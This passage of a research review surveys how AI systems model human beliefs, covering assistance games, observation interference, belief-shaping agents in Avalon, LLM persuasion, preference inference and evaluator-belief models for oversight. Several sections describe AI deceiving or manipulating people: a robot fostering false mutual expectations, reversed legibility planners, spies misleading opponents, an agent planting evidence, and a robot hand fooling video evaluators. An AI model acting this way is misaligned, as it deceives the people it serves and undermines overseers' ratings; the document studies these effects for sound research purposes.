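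| Both expect cooperation (false) | Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 | 72 |

The robot therefore prefers both people to be wrong about each other. Heitzig and Potham note that the better total might justify the manipulation, and both people end up with a higher chance of success than the 1/3 they expected. But the person who would have been certain to succeed now has only a 3/4 chance. The plan also depends on keeping both people ignorant, since either would defect if they learned that the other was going to cooperate.

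Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the divergence between what each person expects others to do and what the robot predicts they will do, but they have not tested it. If a completely wrong expectation counts as a divergence of 1, the two false beliefs in the first row count as 2. These beliefs improve the robot's quantity by about 6.4, so the penalty would have to be at least 3.2 per false belief to remove the incentive. The penalty also covers only people's expectations about each other, not their beliefs about the robot or the physical world. The 2026 version of their model takes a ready-made policy for each person, so a designer who wanted this penalty would have to add the expectations back.

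### Hiding information without deceiving

An assistant can withhold information from a person without deceiving them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to settings where neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. They say that an action *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information. They find three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might interfere.

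The assistant may use interference as a signal. Suppose it can cover a shop's price display and knows that the milk has gone off, but has no other way to tell the person. If both understand that a covered display means bad milk, covering it hides the price but conveys something more important. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if single actions do. This resolves the apparent conflict with a standard theorem that information never makes a single rational decision-maker worse off.

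Interference can also reveal what the person wants. If a shopper always buys the cheaper drink, an assistant that hides the prices can find out which one they prefer. This incentive to interfere disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences.

The remaining incentive to hide information comes from modelling people with a Boltzmann policy. Suppose one option is better than another by 4 on half of all days and by 16 on the rest. With β = 0.5, a person who knows only the average difference of 10 chooses wrongly 0.7% of the time. A person who knows each day's difference chooses wrongly 12% of the time when it is 4 and almost never when it is 16. Their average gain over always taking the worse option falls from 9.93 to 9.76, so the assistant does better by hiding each day's difference. This result assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.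 If a person's error rate does not depend on the size of the difference, hiding it gains nothing.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in either cupboard. If it is on the left, the robot leaves that door open half the time. If it is on the right, the robot always closes the left-hand door. A person who knows this and sees the left-hand door closed will correctly conclude that the mug is on the right with probability 2/3. A person who thinks the robot always leaves the door open when the mug is there will be certain that it is on the right, and will be wrong one time in three. The robot does the same thing in both cases, so a rule against deception has to depend on what the person believes about the robot's policy.

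### Explicit models also help a manipulator

The robot could use the same calculation that led it to correct Anna's belief to find the most useful false belief to give her. Sreedharan and colleagues make this point about robots that signal their intentions. Such a robot makes its goal clear by choosing behaviour that raises the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. Reversing the sign of the planner's objective is enough to make the robot deceive the observer by lowering that probability instead, and the observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which objective the planner has.

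Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, trained players for games in which each player has a secret role. Their method predicts how the other players' beliefs about a player's role will change over the next k moves, and favours moves that lead to profitable beliefs. It gives no reward for honesty or deception as such, so whether the player reveals or hides its role depends on what helps it win. In Avalon, a game in which two spies try to sabotage a team of three, Sane and colleagues compared several versions:

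| Training method | Win rate in Avalon |
|---|---|
| No attempt to influence beliefs | 34% |
| Extra reward for hiding the role at every move | 24% |
| Influencing beliefs, k = 3, one shared estimate of what others believe | 42% |
| Influencing beliefs, k = 3, a separate estimate for each player | 51% |
| Influencing beliefs, k = 1, a separate estimate for each player | 56% |

Rewarding concealment at every move did worse than ignoring beliefs. Keeping a separate estimate for each player worked best, because a spy has to mislead opponents while cooperating with a partner. Looking further ahead did not always help. If the estimated log-probability of each move under each role is off by at most ε, the error in the predicted beliefs can reach 2kε after k moves. In a more visually complex game, the win rate was about 20% with k = 3 and 7% with k = 5, though the results for k = 3 varied a lot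 between training runs. Sane and colleagues trained the players together and did not test them against people or unfamiliar opponents.

They also argue that explicit beliefs make this kind of influence easier to audit, because an inspector can see which beliefs the program treats as valuable. For instance, an inspector could find that a shop's assistant program assigns a high value to customers believing that stock is about to run out. A program that stored only customers' buying policies might learn the same sales tactic without any variable that revealed it.

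Manipulation does not require an explicit belief model. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a persuader chose which facts to reveal to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did very well if it could see what the listener knew and wanted. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. But when the listeners were people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, significantly so when it could see this information. The researchers suggest that it relied on rhetoric instead of planning around the listener's beliefs.

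*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether language models can give others beliefs through actions alone. It adapts the story of Sally and the marble by putting the model in the room and asking it to make Sally hold the false belief. The paper's examples of possible misuse include an AI agent that plants evidence so that others blame a different agent for what it did.

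## Telling a mistaken belief from a different aim

A robot deciding whether to mention the mug needs to know why someone would open the left-hand cupboard. Anna would open it because of a false belief, and Ben because he wants his bowl. Many methods that learn values from behaviour assume that the person knows the facts, so they treat every mistake as a preference or as random error. Other methods could infer beliefs and values together, but different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

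### Inferring what an ignorant person wants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by a set of unknowns: how much they value each outcome, what they believe at the start, how reliably they choose and how easily they give in to temptation. Bayes' rule then gives a joint distribution:

P(values, beliefs, biases | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, beliefs, biases) · P(values, beliefs, biases)

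In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or they may have wanted to avoid the doughnut shop on the shorter route.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner assigns a probability of 0.5 that the person likes noodles best and, independently, 0.5 that the person thinks the shop is open. The person takes the long route with probability 0.9 if both are true and 0.1 otherwise. If the planner sees them take it, the probability that they like noodles best rises to 0.83. A planner that assumed the person knew the shop was closed would stay at 0.5, because they would then take the long route with probability 0.1 whether or not they liked noodles best.

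Evans and colleagues model temptation by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone can then prefer the café from a distance but choose doughnuts when near them. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought the person did. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

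In another test, 71 people each explained one of two routes in their own words. For each route, the model's top three explanations were the same as the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. The model's inferences about strangers are therefore roughly like people's. But the routes were drawings, so there were no real preferences to check either the model's or the participants' explanations against.

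### Inferring how a person thinks the world works

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, replace the real transition function T with the person's own version, Tₕ:

Q(s, a) = Σ Tₕ(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The person follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 1. The method first has people perform tasks with known rewards and finds the Tₕ that makes their actions most probable. It then uses that Tₕ to work out what they want in new tasks.

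One training task is not enough to infer Tₕ. If a person is trying to reach a single target, we could explain any button they press by supposing they think every button leads straight there. Using several targets rules this out, because the same Tₕ has to explain how the person heads for each of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting Tₕ to moves that are actually possible, which treats each button press as an attempt at some real action.

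Reddy and colleagues tested the method in a grid of 49 cells on simulated users with scrambled controls, where a user's "left" button might move them down. The estimate of Tₕ improved as the number of training targets grew. A standard method that assumed users understood the controls failed to learn their rewards, but it succeeded when given the estimated Tₕ. A method that inferred rewards and Tₕ at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

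Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. They played as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected a slower game. An assistant replaced each of their actions with the one whose real result was closest to the result they seemed to expect. With its help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

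This does not prove that the players had false beliefs about the game, because, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, people may understand the real rules but find them too complex to plan with. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and the study did not test whether slowing it down would have helped on its own.

### Learning beliefs and rewards from ratings

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who does not know this might give it a low rating, and the robot could wrongly conclude that the owner dislikes its careful behaviour.

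Their model assumes that people compare the robot's actions with what they would expect it to do, given their own goals and beliefs:

expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the person expects. If the highest rating is 5 and the person gives the robot's three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is about 2.2.

Gong and Zhang tested the method with simulated people who misunderstood a robot's movements on a grid. Some confused up with down, and others had all four directions wrong. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the truth.

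| Method | Reward error, up and down confused | Reward error, all directions wrong | Belief error, up and down confused | Belief error, all directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Adapted version of an earlier joint method | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
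| Standard reward inference, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

When up and down were confused, both methods that assumed correct beliefs learned preferences opposite to the true ones.

In one study, one group of people rated a humanoid coffee-delivery robot and another rated a wheeled one. Carrying an umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Before watching, the humanoid's group expected more spilling and cared more about the robot getting wet than the other group did. In fact, the humanoid was less likely to spill. From the ratings, Gong and Zhang's method correctly inferred both differences between the groups, whereas the version that assumed correct beliefs wrongly inferred that the humanoid's group cared less about the robot getting wet. Each group had only 12 valid participants, and their answers showed which group cared more but gave no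 exact reward function to compare with the estimate.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect knowledge of a person's policy does not determine what they want. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planning rule p, which turns rewards into a policy:

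π = p(R)

The planning rule includes all the person's biases and limitations. For any policy and any reward function, some planning rule connects them. The simplest such rule produces that policy whatever the rewards are. Anna's choice of the left-hand cupboard therefore has many explanations:

| What Anna wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The mug | Sensibly, but with a false belief |
| To open the left-hand cupboard | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |
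| Not to open the left-hand cupboard | By taking the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | By opening the left-hand cupboard whatever the rewards are |

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation must contain enough information to produce the person's policy. The last three kinds in the table contain little else, so they are among the simplest, while a realistic account of human goals and biases needs a longer description. Reversing both the rewards and the planning rule also produces the same behaviour and adds little complexity, so simplicity cannot even determine whether a person likes or dislikes something.

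The simplicity result depends on the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any "reasonable" language, but acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's rewards or planning that it cannot learn from observation alone.

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies when the planning rule is unknown, but their method fixes the rule in advance. They add that fixing the rule still does not guarantee a unique answer.

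### Cara and state-dependent utility

A third visitor to the kitchen shows why. Cara gives each cupboard a probability of 0.5 of containing the mug. The mug is worth 16 to her if it is on the left, where she can easily reach it, and 4 if it is on the right. Her Q-values are therefore

Q(left) = 0.5 × 16 = 8 and Q(right) = 0.5 × 4 = 2,

the same as Anna's. Suppose both hear a noise that is four times as likely if the mug is on the right.

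| | Anna | Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the mug on the left and on the right | 10 and 10 | 16 and 4 |
| Probability of "left" before the noise | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Q-values before the noise | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Probability of "left" after the noise | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Q-values after the noise | 5 and 5 | 3.2 and 3.2 |

Both are now indifferent between the cupboards. This is not a coincidence. If p(s) is the person's probability that the mug is in cupboard s, u(s) its value to them there, and L(s) the probability of the evidence if it is there, then after the evidence

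Q(s) ∝ p(s) · u(s) · L(s).

The product p(s) · u(s) is 8 on the left and 2 on the right for both women. Any evidence changes the ratio of each woman's two Q-values by the same factor, so they always rank the cupboards in the same order. An explicit belief model has separate entries for their beliefs and values, but an observer cannot tell from their rankings which entries are correct.

The difference still matters for a robot meant to help. If the mug is on the right, telling Anna so raises her average reward by 9.46, but telling Cara raises hers by only about 3.3. If speaking carries a penalty of 5, the robot should tell Anna and not Cara.

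A robot that models people with a Boltzmann policy could eventually tell Anna and Cara apart, because the policy depends on the size of the difference between Q-values as well as their order. With β = 0.5, after a noise that is twice as likely if the mug is on the right, Anna would open the left-hand cupboard 84% of the time and Cara 79%. But the robot would have to see this choice about 350 times to reach odds of 20 to 1, and this works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

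Economists call Cara's kind of preference *state-dependent utility*. For example, money may be worth more or less to someone when they are ill. Leonard Savage's classical 1954 theory infers people's probabilities from the bets they prefer, assuming that a prize has the same value in every state. Applied to Cara's choices, the theory gives her Anna's belief of 0.8 and a value of 10 in either cupboard, both of which are wrong.

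In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler allow a person's values to depend on events and find that the person's preferences then fit more than one set of probabilities. They offer economic reasons for choosing one set as the person's beliefs. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* compares two sets of axioms for such preferences. Only the second guarantees unique probabilities, and the first also requires an arbitrary extra probability distribution. Even when values appear not to depend on the state, the second set of axioms can give probabilities that differ from those of the classical theory and that, the paper argues, better represent the person's beliefs.

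### Breaking the tie

A robot can separate Anna from Cara if it can observe a different kind of choice.

| New choice | Anna | Cara | Necessary assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess where the mug is and win a prize worth 10 if correct | guesses left (8 against 2) | has no preference (5 against 5) | The prize is worth the same wherever the mug is |
| Decide which cupboard to keep the mug in | has no preference (10 against 10) | chooses left (16 against 4) | She expects to find the mug where she puts it |
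| After the noise, open a cupboard or pay 4 for the robot to fetch the mug | pays (6 against 5) | opens a cupboard (3.2 against 2.4) | The payment costs her the same wherever the mug is |

These choices work because each removes an unknown. The prize has a known value, so the guess reveals a belief. When the person decides where to keep the mug, its location is certain, so the choice reveals a value. Reddy and colleagues likewise learn Tₕ from tasks with known rewards. A robot could also estimate each woman's belief directly if it knew what she had seen and how she interpreted it.

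Without the assumptions in the last column, the tie can return. For example, if Cara's cost of paying were 6.4 when the mug was on the left and 1.6 when it was on the right, she would pay after the noise, just as Anna does.

Difficult decisions can reveal a person's aims if the observer knows what the person believes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and proves that greater uncertainty makes it easier to learn how they weigh different mistakes. For example, a doctor who thinks missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient will treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 0.2. Only borderline cases reveal this threshold. But if the doctor distrusts the test and thinks a reported chance of 0.2 is really 0.1, treating patients above the same reported chance implies that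 the doctor thinks missing an illness is nine times as bad. The observer needs to know what the doctor believes about the test to tell these two cases apart.

### When people misunderstand the machine

People can also give a machine the wrong instructions because they have false beliefs about it. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a person asks a robot for tea and suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves from the cupboard and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so if it simply makes tea, it will use the poor leaves within its reach.

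The robot can instead simulate the plan using the person's beliefs about what the robot can do. The simulation ends with tea made from good leaves, the ladder next to the cupboard, and the robot having used the ladder. The person's real goal must be some combination of these facts that includes the tea. The robot can ask which ones matter, then look for another way to achieve them. Because the robot knows which false belief produced the plan, it learns from the plan even though the plan would fail in reality.

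*Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that sometimes no single reward function works in both the person's model and the machine's. In its example, a robot has two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot's supervisor has confused them. To make the robot reach the safe state in the supervisor's model, the reward must favour the switch the supervisor thinks is safe. A robot that maximises this reward will press that switch and reach the unsafe state. A reward that favours the other switch would work in reality, but the supervisor would think that reward was wrong.

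This example depends on attaching rewards to the switches. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the robot would press the switch that really leads there, and the same reward would work in both models. The theorem shows that some mismatches cannot be fixed with one reward function, not that this is true whenever people misunderstand a machine.

Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the robot recover the outcomes the person expected:

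1. It finds the best policies for the stated reward in the person's model.
2. It lists the states that all these policies visit as possible goals, and the states that none of them visits as possibly forbidden.
3. It uses its own model to look for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states.
4. If it cannot find one, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

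On grids of up to 144 cells, the robot asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions per problem, depending on the type and size of grid. A simplified version of an earlier method, which asked no questions, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. The new method guarantees no violations when it finds a policy, but it receives the person's model in advance, and the simulated users always answered correctly.

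### Interpreting ratings through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of how the systems behave. If an evaluator misjudges what a system did, the rating applies to what they think it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a system that was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. It sometimes held the hand in front of the ball instead, and evaluators watching on video credited it with a grasp.

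They describe an earlier model that represents the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B. Each row stands for something the evaluator might see, each column for something the machine might have done, and each entry gives the probability the evaluator assigns to that behaviour. An invented matrix for the robot hand could be:

| What the evaluator sees | Hand grasps the ball | Hand is in front of the ball | Hand misses the ball |
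|---|---|---|---|
| The hand seems to hold the ball | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The hand is away from the ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If G lists the true value of each behaviour to the evaluator, the ratings are

ratings = B · G.

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 and the other two behaviours are worth 0. The evaluator gives a rating of 9 when the hand seems to hold the ball and 0 when it is away from it. A system that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would assign the value 9 to holding the hand in front of the ball. Knowing B avoids that mistake but leaves an *ambiguity*, because the ratings also fit any values of the form

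(10 − t, 9t, 0).

With t = 10, for example, the grasp is worth 0 and the trick 90. In general, the ambiguity consists of every possible change to G that leaves all the ratings the same:

ambiguity = { G′ : B · G′ = 0 and some reward function produces G′ }

A side view that made the trick obvious would add the row (0, 1, 0) to the matrix. Its rating of 0 would show that the trick is worthless, and the ambiguity would disappear.

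Evaluators are unlikely to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore generalise the model to *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they value it. The table adapts one of Lang and Forré's examples, with invented ratings in which a security flaw has a value of −10, a syntax error −3, simplicity 1 and validity 2.

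| Code | Flaw the evaluator sees | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −8 |

Code D has a security flaw that the evaluator does not notice. The ratings for A to D are consistent with any value for a flaw, so a system that learned from them might be rewarded for producing flaws. Adding E lets the system infer that a flaw is worth −10, and therefore that D should have received −8.

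Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about the value of any behaviour. This holds whenever the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes they see in the available examples. The evaluator can therefore make mistakes, but must recognise each important problem at least some of the time.

### When a broader model is good enough

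In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it is complete and *covers* the true model, meaning that it can reproduce both the ratings and the real value of each behaviour for every set of values the true model allows. Any reward that fits the ratings under the broader model then gives the correct value for each behaviour.

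A model broader than the true one has at least as much ambiguity, so making it as general as possible can leave ambiguity that a narrower model would remove. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and cannot tell an arrangement from its mirror image. A model that allows any reward for pressing could give +1 to a press in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image. These rewards would cancel out in every rating, so the ratings could never rule them out. Requiring mirror images to have the same reward removes the ambiguity.

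Lang and Forré suggest building a broader model from a large AI model's internal features. One version of the AI model would represent what the system did, and another what the evaluator thinks it did. Developers could create the second version by prompting or retraining the AI model to think like the evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable copy. They would fit a reward to the ratings using the second version's features, then apply that reward to the first version's features.

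Lang and Forré have not tested this proposal, and they note that prompting a model to imitate a person may change its answers without changing its internal features. If the second version still detected the flaw in code D, it would treat the rating of 2 as a judgement of flawed code. The ratings for A to D would then imply that a security flaw has a value of 0 instead of −10.

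## Experiments that add or remove a belief model

A belief model takes effort to build and can be wrong, so a designer needs evidence that adding one improves predictions or helps people. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare systems with and without a belief model. These comparisons are informative only if the systems differ little in other ways.

### People who guess what the machine intends

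*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) studies what people believe about an AI partner's goal. In its opening example, a person and an AI agent have to put out a fire. One must go to a hydrant near the person, and the other to a fire extinguisher. If the agent expects the person to take the nearest tool whatever happens, it makes the longer trip to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch it and adapt, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person.

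The experiments involved about 1,000 people and used a game on a grid of 64 cells. Each player can reach one star and one triangle. The team scores if both players reach the same shape, and gets nothing if they reach different shapes or collide. The players cannot talk, but they can see each other move.

Yu and colleagues built their model of the person in two stages. They first recorded 190 people playing 30 games each with an assigned goal, and trained a neural network to copy their moves. The network correctly predicted 79% of moves by people who were not in its training data, compared with 45% when assuming that everyone takes the shortest path.

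The second stage adds the person's belief about the agent's goal. As in Nakahashi and Yamada's model, the person updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each of the agent's moves. Yu and colleagues' network supplies the probability of each move, so the modelled person expects the agent to move as people do. If the person concludes that the agent probably wants the star, they head for their own star.

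Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three agents, each with a different simulated partner. The *self-play* agent trained with a copy of itself. The *behaviour* agent trained with the network that copies people, which makes no inference about the agent's goal. The *belief* agent trained with the same network plus the belief update. Two other agents, FCP (Fictitious Co-Play) and MEP (Maximum Entropy Population-based training), trained with eight varied artificial partners and used no human data. The table shows average team scores over 10,000 simulated games.

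| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | FCP | MEP | Behaviour agent | Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Copies people, ignores the agent's intentions | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Copies people, infers the agent's intentions | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief agent gained 0.11 over the behaviour agent when the partner inferred intentions, but lost about 0.06 when the partner did not. Its advantage with real people therefore depends on whether they infer intentions.

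Yu and colleagues divided 400 people among the five agents and had each person play 30 games. Teams with the belief agent scored significantly higher than all the others. The behaviour agent did significantly better than the self-play agent, but not significantly better than FCP. Human data alone therefore gave no clear advantage over practice with varied partners, and scores improved further only when the simulated partner also inferred the agent's goal. In a simpler game with 300 other people, the self-play, behaviour and belief agents ranked in the same order.

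### What produced the gain

The behaviour and belief agents used the same training method and human data, which rules out many other explanations. But their simulated partners differed in more than whether they had a belief. The behaviour agent's partner responded only to the current positions, while the belief agent's partner also responded to the agent's earlier moves. A history-dependent policy could also respond to those moves without any variable for what the person believes.

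Yu and colleagues' network predicted people's moves better when it received the history of both players' actions, and belief inference improved predictions in nearly all the scenarios they checked. In the 400-person test, the network predicted 61% of people's moves with a randomly chosen goal and 73% with a goal inferred from the agent's moves. However, a random goal is a weak baseline, and they did not train an agent with a history-dependent network as its partner. Their results show that modelling how people react to the agent's earlier moves helps, but not that the model has to contain a belief.

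The belief model also predicted individual guesses poorly. In a separate test, 200 people watched part of a route and guessed which of two goals the traveller was heading for. They were right 59% of the time. The belief model's prediction matched their guess 58% of the time, and a version that assumed shortest paths matched it 50%. Yu and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. The belief model scored 0.75. Giving each goal a probability of one half every time would have scored 0.69, if they used natural logarithms, as is usual.

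A rough model can still help if it leads the agent to move in a way that makes its goal clear. In one layout, the belief agent first moved up, towards its star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play agent moved down, which did not clearly indicate either goal, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same shape as the agent. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to show a preference, and the belief agent had almost no advantage over the self-play agent.

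Another experiment supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues showed 300 people the routes of agents with different training. When an agent had no incentive to be clear, people identified its goal 55% to 60% of the time. They did significantly better when training rewarded the agent for moves from which the belief model could infer its goal, and best when that model assumed agents move like people instead of taking shortest paths. Nakahashi and Yamada's implicit guidance agent also helped people by choosing informative moves.

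Everyone in these games could see the whole grid, so the experiments tested beliefs about a partner's goal, not false beliefs about where something is.

### How people explain someone else's actions

Cognitive scientists have removed beliefs from models of how people interpret behaviour, to see which judgements the models then fail to reproduce. In the main experiment by Baker and colleagues, a student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

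Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, although there was no Mexican truck, and that he had wrongly expected to find one behind the building. The full model reaches the same conclusion by combining four probabilities:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the student sees, D is what he wants, and A is what he does. B₀ is his belief before he looks, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B stands for both. The factors, read from right to left, cover what he starts with, what he can see, how seeing it changes his belief, and what he then does.

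One simplified model assumes that the student knows where every truck is, so it cannot explain why he would walk round the building and come back. Another gives him an initial belief that never changes. In the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues added a version with no penalty for walking. They also added a "motion heuristic", which has no mental states and predicts ratings directly from how far the student moves towards each truck, using ten weights fitted to people's answers. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with people's average ratings.

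| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student's belief never changes | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The 2011 and 2017 results are probably not independent evidence, because both papers describe 16 participants and the same set of 78 scenarios. The 2011 analysis used 54 of the scenarios and the 2017 analysis used 73.

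Removing false beliefs made the model worse at matching people's judgments of both what the student believed and what he wanted. A planner that uses an indirect representation and assumes the person knows the facts can therefore infer the wrong goal. The version with a fixed belief did no better at matching judgments of what he wanted, so the model needs to update beliefs as well as represent them.

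The motion heuristic is an exception, because it matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, even though it represents no beliefs. But its predictions fell into two clusters and missed most of the variation within each, and it was the worst of the 2017 models at matching judgements about desires.

A second experiment showed the heuristic's limits more clearly. The three food carts were now invisible to the participants, who had to infer each cart's location from a customer's route. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version with no false beliefs and 0.46 for the version with free walking. The heuristic reached 0.61, even though it had 48 weights fitted to the new task, while the full model used the same principles for both tasks.

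These studies compared the models with other people's judgements, not with the truth. The student was a shape on a screen and had no real beliefs. The results are useful for predicting how an onlooker will interpret a robot's movements, but they do not show that a robot would predict people's actions better by reasoning in the same way.

### Judging sentences about belief

People also talk about each other's beliefs, and a robot might have to decide whether what they say is plausible. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) asked people to watch a player solve a puzzle with locked doors and hidden keys, and to judge how plausible statements about the player's beliefs were. A model that jointly inferred the player's goals, beliefs and plans fitted people's answers much better than pure logical deduction or methods that ignored mental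 states. It also fitted them much better than a version that inferred mental states but left out intermediate plans, such as fetching a key to open a door.

A second paper explains how a computer can connect ordinary sentences to probabilities. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a language model translates each sentence into a formula. The formula compares the probability the player gives to some fact with a threshold for the word used. The thresholds, which the researchers fitted to people's ratings, are 0.75 for "believes", 0.95 for "must" and 0.2 for "might". Applied to Anna, who thinks with probability 0.8 that the mug is in the left-hand cupboard when it is in the right-hand one, they give these results:

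| Sentence | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes the mug is on the left | probability of "left" at least 0.75 | true |
| Anna thinks the mug must be on the left | probability of "left" at least 0.95 | false |
| Anna thinks the mug might be on the right | probability of "right" at least 0.2 | true |
| Anna doesn't know that the mug is on the right | it is there, and her probability for it is below 0.75 | true |

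The system is not given the player's probabilities, so it assigns weights to many candidate beliefs and updates the weights as the player moves. It generates these candidates by dividing k equal units of probability among n states in every possible way. With three boxes and four units, this gives 15 candidates.

In one puzzle, the player walks past boxes 1 and 2, looks in box 3 and finds it empty. The sentence "the player thought that the blue key must be in box 3" becomes more plausible when the player looks there, and stays plausible afterwards because it is about what the player believed earlier. The player then passes box 2 again on the way to box 1, so they probably now think the key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2, although their first walk past box 1 had suggested otherwise.

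One group of participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and another group rated how likely the sentences were to be true. The full model's ratings correlated highly with people's. Versions with parts of the mental model removed did not explain people's ratings, and neither did GPT-4o or Gemini Pro, two leading language models of 2024, though newer ones may do better. As in the food-truck studies, the model was compared with observers' judgments, and nobody used the inferred beliefs to help the player.

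### Goal-based and black-box predictors

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared predictors with different amounts of built-in structure. They call the most structured one a "theory of mind", but it contains no beliefs. It assumes that a driver chooses the plan with the highest total reward,

R = θ · φ(states, actions),

where φ lists features such as distance from other cars and progress along the road, and θ gives their weights. The robot learns θ from recorded driving. The model even assumes that the driver already knows the robot's plan, so the driver has nothing to be mistaken about. The study therefore tests the value of assuming goals, not the value of modelling beliefs.

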